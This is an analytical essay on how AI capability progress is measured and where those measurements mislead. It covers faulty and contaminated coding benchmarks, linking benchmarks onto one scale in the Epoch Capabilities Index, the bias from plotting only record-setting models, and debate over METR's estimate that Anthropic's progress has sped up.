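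Like the faulty FrontierMath problems, these tasks can create a false ceiling. If a share f of the tasks is impossible to pass and P is the chance of solving a sound task, then

measured score = (1 − f) × P

With 82 impossible tasks out of 500, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The ceiling also affects how to interpret the slowdown. Using the formula for test scores from the first section, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a gain of 0.35 units of ability if the true ceiling were 100%, but 1.25 units, about three and a half times as much, if it were 83.6%.

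Models could still pass some of the faulty tasks, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, which suggests that they had seen those tasks in training. Contamination therefore raised scores that the benchmark's faults were lowering. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten entries on the official leaderboard together solve 91% of the tasks, or about 455. Only 418 tasks are outside the group that OpenAI found faulty, so at least 37 of the faulty tasks can be passed.

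OpenAI's audit examined tasks its model had trouble with, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests to check solutions that had already passed, and these tests rejected 17.7% of such solutions from the median entry in the top 30. At that rate, a score of 78% would drop to about 64%. The published scores don't show the true level of ability unless they are corrected for both kinds of fault.

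OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then, scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision, and they found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real number could be higher.

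The best score was 80.3%, but no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but the agent review found that problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. The model may have passed the rest by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering them from training, or the reviewers may have wrongly called some tasks broken.

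The faults can't account for the whole rise, however. Even if models had failed all 249 tasks at the start and passed all of them eight months later, that would explain only 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 would have to come from tasks the engineers had not judged to be broken.

OpenAI may have had a competitive reason to drop SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models did better on it than their general ability predicted. But OpenAI published examples of the benchmark's faults that others can check, and it later rejected the replacement it had chosen. Among the seven companies' flagship model cards, Dong and colleagues also found none that reported SWE-bench Verified after April 2026.

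### When dropping a benchmark does no harm

Developers have good reasons to drop a benchmark that is saturated or broken. Running it costs money, and publishing small differences between scores near the ceiling can lead readers to mistake noise for progress. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the design stage when they will revise or retire a test. A rule fixed in advance prevents a developer from retiring a test just because its latest model did badly.

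*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) discloses its rule for excluding data. When estimating how often companies improve on their own results, it leaves out scores on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, another older reasoning test, from after the last date on which any leading model set a new record. Those later scores were so close to the ceiling that they would have distorted the estimate. Applying the same rule to a chart of scores would still remove the plateau, but readers who know the rule can add the missing scores back.

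Readers can see what a selective report leaves out only if the full table remains available. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, never removes a model it has tested. It keeps each score under the version of the test that produced it and labels models that are no longer accessible. The default display shows only the last twelve months, which does no harm because anyone can restore the older results.

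Running old models on new tests fills gaps that publication rules can't. *The Moving Target* (2026) does this for trust benchmarks, applying one protocol to three generations of models from each of four open-source families. This is harder with commercial models because their developers may withdraw them.

A rerun is also of little use if the new test is so hard that every old model scores zero. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they counted a run as a success only if it matched the contest's winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. When they required only the median human result, the ten best later models were statistically tied. With a graded score that kept rising after a model passed the median human, they could distinguish models in both groups and compare old and new models on the same tasks.

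### What solved tasks can still show

A pass/fail score also discards information about how a model solved the task. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, an agentic benchmark, with three attempts per model. On one task that asked for faster code, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9-fold and the other two had 1.3-fold.

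*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether such differences could replace the missing scores. The researchers simulated saturation using past models. For each half-year, the saturated benchmark consisted of the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. The researchers then tried to predict how well new models would do on the remaining, harder tasks, using only transcripts (records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use) of the easy tasks that the new models had solved.

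The most accurate method had an AI judge compare transcripts from two models at a time. Across 16 models and four subjects, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The typical errors were therefore about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability. The transcripts evidently contain information that the scores lack, but the comparison overstates the method's advantage because the baseline gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. That average is bound to be too low when models are improving. A baseline that also allowed for the recent rate of improvement would have been more accurate.

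The gain over the baseline was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, the judge did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests on different half-years. Removing the model's reasoning from the transcripts raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, and companies often keep that reasoning private. Even without seeing any reasoning, though, the judge beat the baseline in coding on all six commercial models tested.

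When the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in early 2025, the method badly underestimated their mathematical ability, by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error, though the difference was not statistically significant. Using these estimates to extend a saturated benchmark would have produced a smoother trend than the real one, because the method missed a sharp jump in ability.

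## Does putting all benchmarks on one scale solve the problem?

When some models have taken both an old benchmark and its successor, their scores show how much harder the successor is. Analysts can then place both benchmarks, and every model that took either of them, on a single scale. Ho and colleagues described such a scale in November 2025, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method works fairly well even when models reach a benchmark's maximum score or when benchmarks change. But it doesn't give capability a natural unit, and it relies heavily on the few benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones.

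### How the method works

The method uses the formula for test scores from the first section, with an ability θ for each model and a difficulty d and slope a for each benchmark. None of these can be observed directly, so a program estimates them. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts the scores, and adjusts the values to make the squared errors as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues ran it on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another.

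The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving every slope, leaves every predicted score the same. The paper set them with the WinoGrande benchmark, but Epoch now sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Those models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, taking the June 2024 version of Claude, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 index points. Epoch has also replaced the single best fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

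A benchmark's slope matters as much as its difficulty. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same 60-percentage-point rise in score represents far more progress on WeirdML.

### An example with three models and two benchmarks

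Suppose three models take an old benchmark, which is nearly saturated, and a new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | 98% | 73% |

The real program fits everything at once, but the logic is easier to follow in steps, using the rearranged formula ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − d).

1. Give the old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which sets the scale. Model A's 50% then means an ability of 0, and model B's 88% means an ability of ln(0.88/0.12), or 2.0.
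2. Use A and B to place the new benchmark. The left-hand side of the formula is −2.9 for A's score there and −1.0 for B's. It rises by about 2 while ability rises by 2, so the new benchmark's slope is about 1. B is one unit below its difficulty, which must be 3.
3. Use the new benchmark to place model C. Its 73% puts it one unit above the difficulty, at 4.

On the old benchmark alone, C's ability would have been very uncertain, because a score of 96% would give an ability estimate of 3.2 and a score of 99% would give 4.6. On the new benchmark, a three-point change from 72% to 75% moves the estimate by only about 0.15 units. Linking the benchmarks has removed the ceiling effect, and would have done so even if C had never taken the old one.

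However, the estimate of C's ability now depends on model A's score on the new benchmark. If A had scored 3% instead of 5%, the benchmark's slope would be 1.25 and C's ability would be 3.6. If A had scored 7%, C's ability would be 4.5. C's measured lead over B varies from 1.6 to 2.5 units across the three cases, even though C's own scores are the same. On a test with a hundred questions, chance alone could easily move A's score by two points.

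### What linking can't repair

Such errors would mostly average out if dozens of models had scores on both benchmarks, but with only a few, they carry over to every later benchmark in the chain. Suppose each link has an error of 0.3 units. After four links, the typical error is 0.6 units if the errors are independent, but 1.2 units if they all go in the same direction. At the paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year, 1.2 units is more than two years of progress.

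Contamination could push the errors in the same direction. If newer models have seen an old benchmark's questions in training, their scores on it are too high, and so are their estimated abilities. The next benchmark then appears harder than it is, because models with high estimated abilities do poorly on it. Every model that later does well on it therefore gets too much credit.

Two indexes can also have too little data in common to be compared. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has built its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and it has so few links to the public data that its scores can't be compared with Epoch's.

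Linking the benchmarks also doesn't remove their faults. The paper's curve rises to 100%, so if faulty tasks keep good models below that level, the models look less able than they are. Hardly any model scores well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are. The choice of benchmarks also affects how the results are weighted. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any new data.

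Selective reporting is also a problem, because many of the scores come from developers. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its *FAQ* and says it addresses the problem by adding its own test results and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome.

### How much depends on a few benchmarks

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tested these weaknesses on a similar scale. To find out how fast the price of a given level of AI ability is falling, Zhu estimated abilities for 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Some of those scores are repeats, and they cover only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

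Coverage is also uneven, because developers and testers evaluate leading models much more often than others. The median standard error of the ability estimates was 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 in the most capable fifth. It was about twice as large for models released in 2024 as for those released in 2026. The early part of a trend is therefore less certain than the recent part, and any claim that progress has sped up depends on comparing the two.

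Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, connect models from before and after July 2024. Zhu fits these first and holds them fixed, so any fault in them affects the whole scale. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. Zhu checked whether models of equal overall ability did equally well on each anchor regardless of release year. Nine anchors had enough data, and six failed the test: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between models from different years. Zhu could not run a more direct test, comparing models released before and after each benchmark, on seven of the ten anchors because nearly all the models are newer than those benchmarks.

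Removing the six suspect anchors barely changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998) but greatly changed the estimated fall in prices. Zhu's estimates of the yearly fall in price per token at constant ability, converted into percentages, are as follows.

| Treatment of error in the ability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
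| Draw many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |

The first two drops are statistically clear and the third, from the method that Zhu had chosen in advance, is not.

These are rates of price change, so they don't imply that the measured growth in capability would also halve. The average ability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and 1.55 without the six. Removing the six halved the estimated extra price of each standard deviation of ability. (Measuring in standard deviations hides any uniform stretching of the scale, so this comparison is weak evidence about the overall rate.) But the result does show that two scales can rank models almost identically and still put different distances between them. The slope and shape of a capability trend depend on those distances.

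Ho and colleagues' own check is more reassuring. They dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times, and 95% of the resulting growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But random removal would seldom remove all the suspect links at once, so this test is less demanding than Zhu's.

### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues estimated their growth rate of 0.55 units a year from models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the line to bend once, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year (roughly 8 index points) before the bend and 0.69 units a year (roughly 16 index points) after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

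Later figures are close to these. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor that blogs about AI, reports that Epoch's May 2026 update gave roughly 8 points a year before the change and 15.5 after it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The second comparison divides the data by model type instead of by date alone, so it isn't a repeat measurement of the speed-up.

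The evidence for a speed-up is decent but not overwhelming. The 1.95-fold increase falls just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues set for detecting an acceleration, and their procedure often raised false alarms on simulated data with steady progress. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the speed-up shrank to about 1.7 times and its estimated start moved to mid-2024. They also note that the doubling time of METR's horizons may have shortened from seven months to four at around the same time, which would be a speed-up of 1.75 times.

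The benchmarks were changing in the same period. Ho and colleagues list release dates for 39 of them. Of these, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, and only one (GPQA) came out in the fifteen months before that. Many older benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, while many newer ones test difficult mathematics, programming or computer use.

A change of this kind can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose models' knowledge improves by a steady 8 points a year and their reasoning by a steady 15. If the scores before 2024 come mainly from knowledge tests and those after 2024 mainly from reasoning tests, the index will show the rate of progress nearly doubling, although neither skill has sped up. Dropping benchmarks at random wouldn't reveal this, because the remaining ones would still shift from knowledge to reasoning in 2024.

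The speed-up may be real, and the arrival of reasoning models is a plausible cause. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in the paper's data was a reasoning model. The estimated date of the speed-up is several months too early to fit this explanation neatly, but the estimate is imprecise. Measuring the trend in each skill separately would help to decide between the explanations. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering, according to its *Overview*. If the speed-up also appears within mathematics, on benchmarks that span the whole period, a shift from knowledge tests to mathematics tests can't have caused it.

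A more ambitious remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to their measure of general ability. The second distinguished models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. But estimating several abilities takes more data than estimating one. Zhu wanted to check whether a single ability was enough, but the table of scores was too sparse to tell. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) has separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs reached a different solution from the others, which moved the dates at which models match various groups of people by a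 few months to years.

### Which claims depend on the scale

Some claims about progress hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Others hold only if the distances between models are also right, and a few depend on the scale's zero or unit, which are arbitrary.

| Claim | With a different zero or unit | With the scale stretched unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Holds | Holds |
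| A company matched the best model six months later | Holds | Holds |
| Progress follows a straight line | Holds | May fail |
| Progress was twice as fast after April 2024 | Holds | May fail |
| The frontier rises by 15 points a year | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fails | Fails |

The last claim comes from dividing 150 by 130. On the paper's scale, the same two models score 2.65 and 1.81. Dividing those scores would make GPT-5 46% more capable, so neither percentage is meaningful.

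Changing the scale's unit doesn't affect the speed-up, because the speed-up is a ratio of two slopes. But stretching only the lower part of the scale, so that each unit of ability below the April 2024 frontier counts as 1.95 units, would make the trend a straight line. To predict the same scores on this new scale, every benchmark's curve would need a kink at that level of ability. That is a good reason to prefer the original scale, but it rests on a preference for simple curves, since both scales fit the scores equally well. A stretch that varied gradually along the scale could turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but it couldn't create a sharp corner. An abrupt change in slope would therefore be stronger evidence of a real change than a gradual one, if there were enough frontier models to tell the two apart.

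Curves of different shapes can also fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Both explained almost the same share of the variation (an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the straight line) and did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. But with the S-curve, going from 88% to 98% takes nearly five times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 60%, while with the straight line both take the same increase.

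Time lags avoid this difficulty because an analyst can measure them in calendar time. According to Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months at the average rate of progress. An analyst could instead record when each company first matched a given rival model, which gives the lag in months without using the units. But a measure that doesn't depend on the units can still be imprecise. Ho and colleagues also compared models of similar ability to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level was falling. Their estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, depending on the level chosen.

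### Can the scale earn its unit?

Epoch AI claims more for the index than the scores alone can support. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and it treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

A sceptic would reply that capability has no unit. Suppose Alice scores ten marks more than Bob on a mathematics exam, and Bob scores ten more than Carol. The exam can show who is better at mathematics, but not that the two gaps in ability are equal. Its author could have changed the differences in marks by adding easy or hard questions. The formula behind the index does produce equal intervals, but they are equal steps in the tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly. They aren't necessarily equal steps in usefulness, intelligence or anything else that people mean by capability.

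People's impressions of progress don't clearly support the index. When the paper's analysis includes older models, GPT-4 is 0.61 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is 0.99 units above GPT-4, but many people found the second jump smaller. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel more gradual, and they warn that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Both points are reasonable, but if impressions can be wrong by this much, we can't usefully define a unit as an improvement that people find equally impressive.

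A better defense is that we can justify a scale's unit if the scale predicts something outside itself. Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between, and there is no reason to treat either liquid as the correct standard. Physicists eventually defined a scale using the laws of heat, which hold for any substance. Similarly, a one-point increase on an AI index would need to correspond to the same change in some important outcome anywhere on the scale.

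METR's time horizon is the best candidate so far. Ho and colleagues fitted the link between the index and the horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and reported an R² of 0.85 on the models they had held back. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA alone, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. According to Epoch AI, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points at the index's launch. The index therefore helps predict an outcome that it wasn't fitted to, and over the range tested its points can be roughly translated into task length.

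This correlation still doesn't give capability a unit. Any two measures that rise with release date will correlate, so a more demanding test would check whether, among models released at about the same time, those with a higher index also have longer horizons. Even then, the unit would be logarithmic task length rather than hours.

Prices are a second outside check, and the index's units do less well on it. If a step in ability had a stable commercial value, it should raise a model's price by a similar proportion over time. In Zhu's data, with every anchor included and the ability estimates taken at face value, the effect of one standard deviation of ability on the logarithm of price fell from 1.24 in the first 13-month window to 0.63 in the last. Without the six suspect anchors, it rose from 0.27 to 0.49. Competition between sellers could change the price of ability even on a perfect scale,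 so neither result rules out a stable unit. But the choice of anchors determines whether the price premium for extra ability seems to fall or rise, and prices can't validate the scale's unit until that disagreement is explained.

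## What does plotting only the best models do to the line?

A capability index gives every model a score, but most charts of progress follow only the best models. They usually plot the running maximum, which is the best score that any model has achieved up to a given date. If successive models score x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the running maximum after n models is

Mₙ = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

This line can rise or stay level, but it can't fall. If a developer's new model is worse than its last one, the line looks the same as if no model had come out. If a developer withdraws the record holder, the line stays at that model's score.

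In the following made-up example, each model is 2 points better than the one before, and each test result has some error.

| Model | True ability | Measured score | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 18 | 16 | 19 |
| 6 | 20 | 21 | 21 |

Model 3 got a lucky test score. The running maximum hides the drop that followed and shows a plateau, although the models kept improving. The errors in the test scores average half a point, but the running maximum is 1.5 points too high on average because it keeps the lucky result and leaves out the unlucky ones.

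Real records can be just as doubtful. On Epoch AI's list of record holders among non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash took the lead in December 2024 with 135.2 index points, 0.9 more than the previous holder, but the plausible range for its score ran from 124.3 to 136.9.

### How far the best model stands above the rest

Suppose that some models are equally good and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the top score will be 0.56σ above their true level with 2 models, 1.54σ with 10, and 2.51σ with 100. Going from 2 models to 10 therefore raises the expected top score about as much as going from 10 to 100.

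If analysts took the best of ten models every year, this bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But the number of models has been growing, and then the slope depends on how common exceptional scores are. With a normal distribution, they become rare very quickly. With an exponential tail, they become rare more slowly, and the chance of a score above x is

P(X > x) = exp(−x/b)

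where b sets the spread. The expected best of n such scores is

b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ b × (ln n + 0.58)

If the number of models grows exponentially, so that n = n₀ × exp(gt), the expected best is about

b × (ln n₀ + 0.58) + b × g × t

Plotting only the best models gives a straight line over time with slope b × g, even though the typical model never changes. The table shows how far the best model is from the average one, in standard deviations, when the total number of models doubles every year.

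| Year | Models so far | Normal distribution | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.87 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.16 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 80 | 2.43 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.67 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 320 | 2.90 | 5.35 |

The yearly gain shrinks from 0.33 to 0.23 with the normal distribution but stays between 0.67 and 0.69 with the exponential tail. In the exponential case, a chart of the best model would look like steady progress.

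The calculation is the same whether the scores differ because of luck in testing or because some models really are better. If some models really are better, the best one is as good as it looks, but it would be a mistake to conclude that models in general had improved.

This effect can't explain most of the rise in the Epoch index. For a yearly doubling in the number of models to add 14 points a year, b would have to be about 20 points, as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In Zhu's data, the typical model has also improved.

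The number of records is further evidence that models improved. If they never did, the nth model would have a one-in-n chance of setting a record, so each doubling in the number of models would add only about 0.7 records. Epoch's list has six records by non-reasoning models between May 2024 and early February 2025. For luck alone to produce that many, the total number of models would have had to grow about 400-fold in nine months. Testers favor promising models, which raises the count somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain six records.

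### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also pick the best of many model variants before anyone else sees a score. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a developer can test several variants there privately, publish the best one and retract the others (*The Leaderboard Illusion*).

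In a simulation of private testing with up to 50 variants, testing 20 raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes. If the noise is normal, the best of 20 variants scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. With that much noise, five variants would give a gain of about 31 points, and 50 would give about 60. In another simulation, a developer who tested several variants and published only the best ranked higher than a competitor who didn't know about this strategy.

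How misleading such a gain is depends on why the variants' scores differ. If the variants are equally good, the whole 50 points come from luck and would disappear in a new round of voting. If they really differ, choosing the best is ordinary product development. In between, the part of the gain that lasts is

lasting gain = measured gain × (variance of true quality / total variance)

If half the variance comes from real differences, 25 of the 50 points would last. The leaderboard's operators could remove the other 25 by discarding the private votes and scoring the published variant from scratch.

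A developer who always tests 20 variants gets the same advantage each time, so its trend is too high but has the right slope. If it goes from 2 variants to 20 over two years, its best score rises by about 35 points without any improvement in its typical variant. (Training the variants to do well on the leaderboard is a different strategy with different effects.)

### Fitting curves to a series of records

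Records also cause trouble when analysts ask what shape a trend has. When Krakauer compared straight lines with S-curves on five benchmarks, he fitted them to the running maximum. He tried two S-curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than it left its floor, and chose between the shapes with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the fitted curve gives to the data. A lower value is better.

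| Benchmark | Records | AIC of the better S-curve | AIC of the line | Ceiling of the chosen S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 (logistic) | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 (logistic) | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 34.7 (Gompertz) | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 (logistic) | 43.5 | line chosen |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 (logistic) | 36.0 | line chosen |

Only GPQA Diamond clearly favors an S-curve. Krakauer takes the estimated 104% ceiling on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to mean that the benchmark isn't saturated yet. But no model can score 104%, so the estimate also shows that ten records provide little information about where a curve will level off.

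Even on GPQA, the S-curve's lead of 12.9 disappears with the correction that statisticians usually add to the AIC for samples this small. The correction is 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of fitted quantities and n is the number of records. Counting the size of the errors, each S-curve has five fitted quantities and the line has three. With eight records, the correction adds 30 to the S-curve's AIC and 6 to the line's. The straight line would then have the lower AIC on all five benchmarks. Krakauer calls conclusions from so few data provisional.

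Both versions of the criterion also assume that the points have independent errors, but successive records don't, because each record is the previous one plus a step. With an exponential tail and no improvement, the steps are independent, but the ninth and tenth records have a correlation of √(9/10), or 0.95. If an analyst fitted an ordinary regression line to ten such records, equally spaced in time, the true standard error of the slope would be about three and a half times the reported one. A series built from steps also tends to drift above or below any straight line for a while, and a curve-fitting program can easily fit this drift as if it were a real bend.

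Analysts can avoid much of this by modeling the steps between records, or by fitting all the models and not only the record holders. They can also compare curves by how well each predicts data it wasn't fitted to, as Epoch AI did in a separate analysis. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

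Testing a fit on hidden models is most convincing when those models are newer than the ones used in the fit. On a running maximum, a hidden record from the middle of the series must lie between the records before and after it, so almost any smooth curve that fits the other records will predict it well.

### When one developer overtakes another

The industry's frontier follows whichever developer's line is highest, so it can bend even when none of those lines does. Suppose developer A starts at 130 points and gains 8 a year, while developer B starts at 122 and gains 16. B catches up after one year. The frontier rises by 8 points in the first year and 16 in the second, so the rate of progress seems to double although neither developer has sped up. If every developer's line is straight, the frontier can only bend upwards, because a developer must be improving faster than the leader to overtake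 it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split the frontier of the Epoch index by developer and found that the 2024 speed-up was real but mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast around the time of its first reasoning models, and the company then led for long enough that its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

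On this account, two companies each sped up once, at different times. The frontier did not double its speed twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before. The data for a single company are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, but separating the companies changes how one should read the best-known recent estimate of acceleration.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) draws on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A fourth dates from 2022.

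In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

Leaving out unreleased models can hide an acceleration. If a company starts to hold back its best models for longer, its public trend will flatten even if its research continues at the same pace. But adding unreleased models only at the end of the series can exaggerate an acceleration. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 15 points a year and are released three months after training ends. If an analyst plots the older models at their release dates and the newest at the end of its training, the last point will be nearly 4 points above the old line. Measured over one year, progress would appear 1.25 times as fast.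 METR's time-horizon chart has a related problem, since METR also chooses which models to test. Analysts can avoid these distortions by using the same kind of date and the same rule for including models throughout.

Some of the unreleased models may also add little information. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and noticed that two of the unreleased points share dates with public models. The models in each pair are only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. If each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, as dprkay suspects, its points aren't independent evidence of a trend.

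Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Luisa Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, says almost all were around two. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

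### A jump or a faster pace?

Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for such a jump, Ord estimates that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay took a similar approach and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before Mythos also fit the data well.

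These readings describe the past year in the same way but lead to very different forecasts for the next one. If the rate after a 1.9-fold speed-up is 29 points a year, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. The rough division below assumes that Anthropic gained 29 points in the past year.

| Reading | One-off jump | Continuing pace | Expected gain next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pace only | 0 | 29 a year | 29 |
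| A jump and a 1.4-fold speed-up | 8 | 21 a year | 21 |
| A jump only | 14 | 15 a year | 15 |

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, since compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in a few large steps. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Rodriguez also cites, gives a better reply. He points out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

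The redactions make that reply hard to check. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi, and Anthropic's cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are also commercially sensitive.

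The other main rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training sped up Anthropic's progress in late 2025, as it had OpenAI's a year earlier. This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 that METR gets when it includes all developers. Rodriguez replies that a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That is unconvincing because, according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test the explanations for Anthropic's smaller lead over its rivals' pace. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

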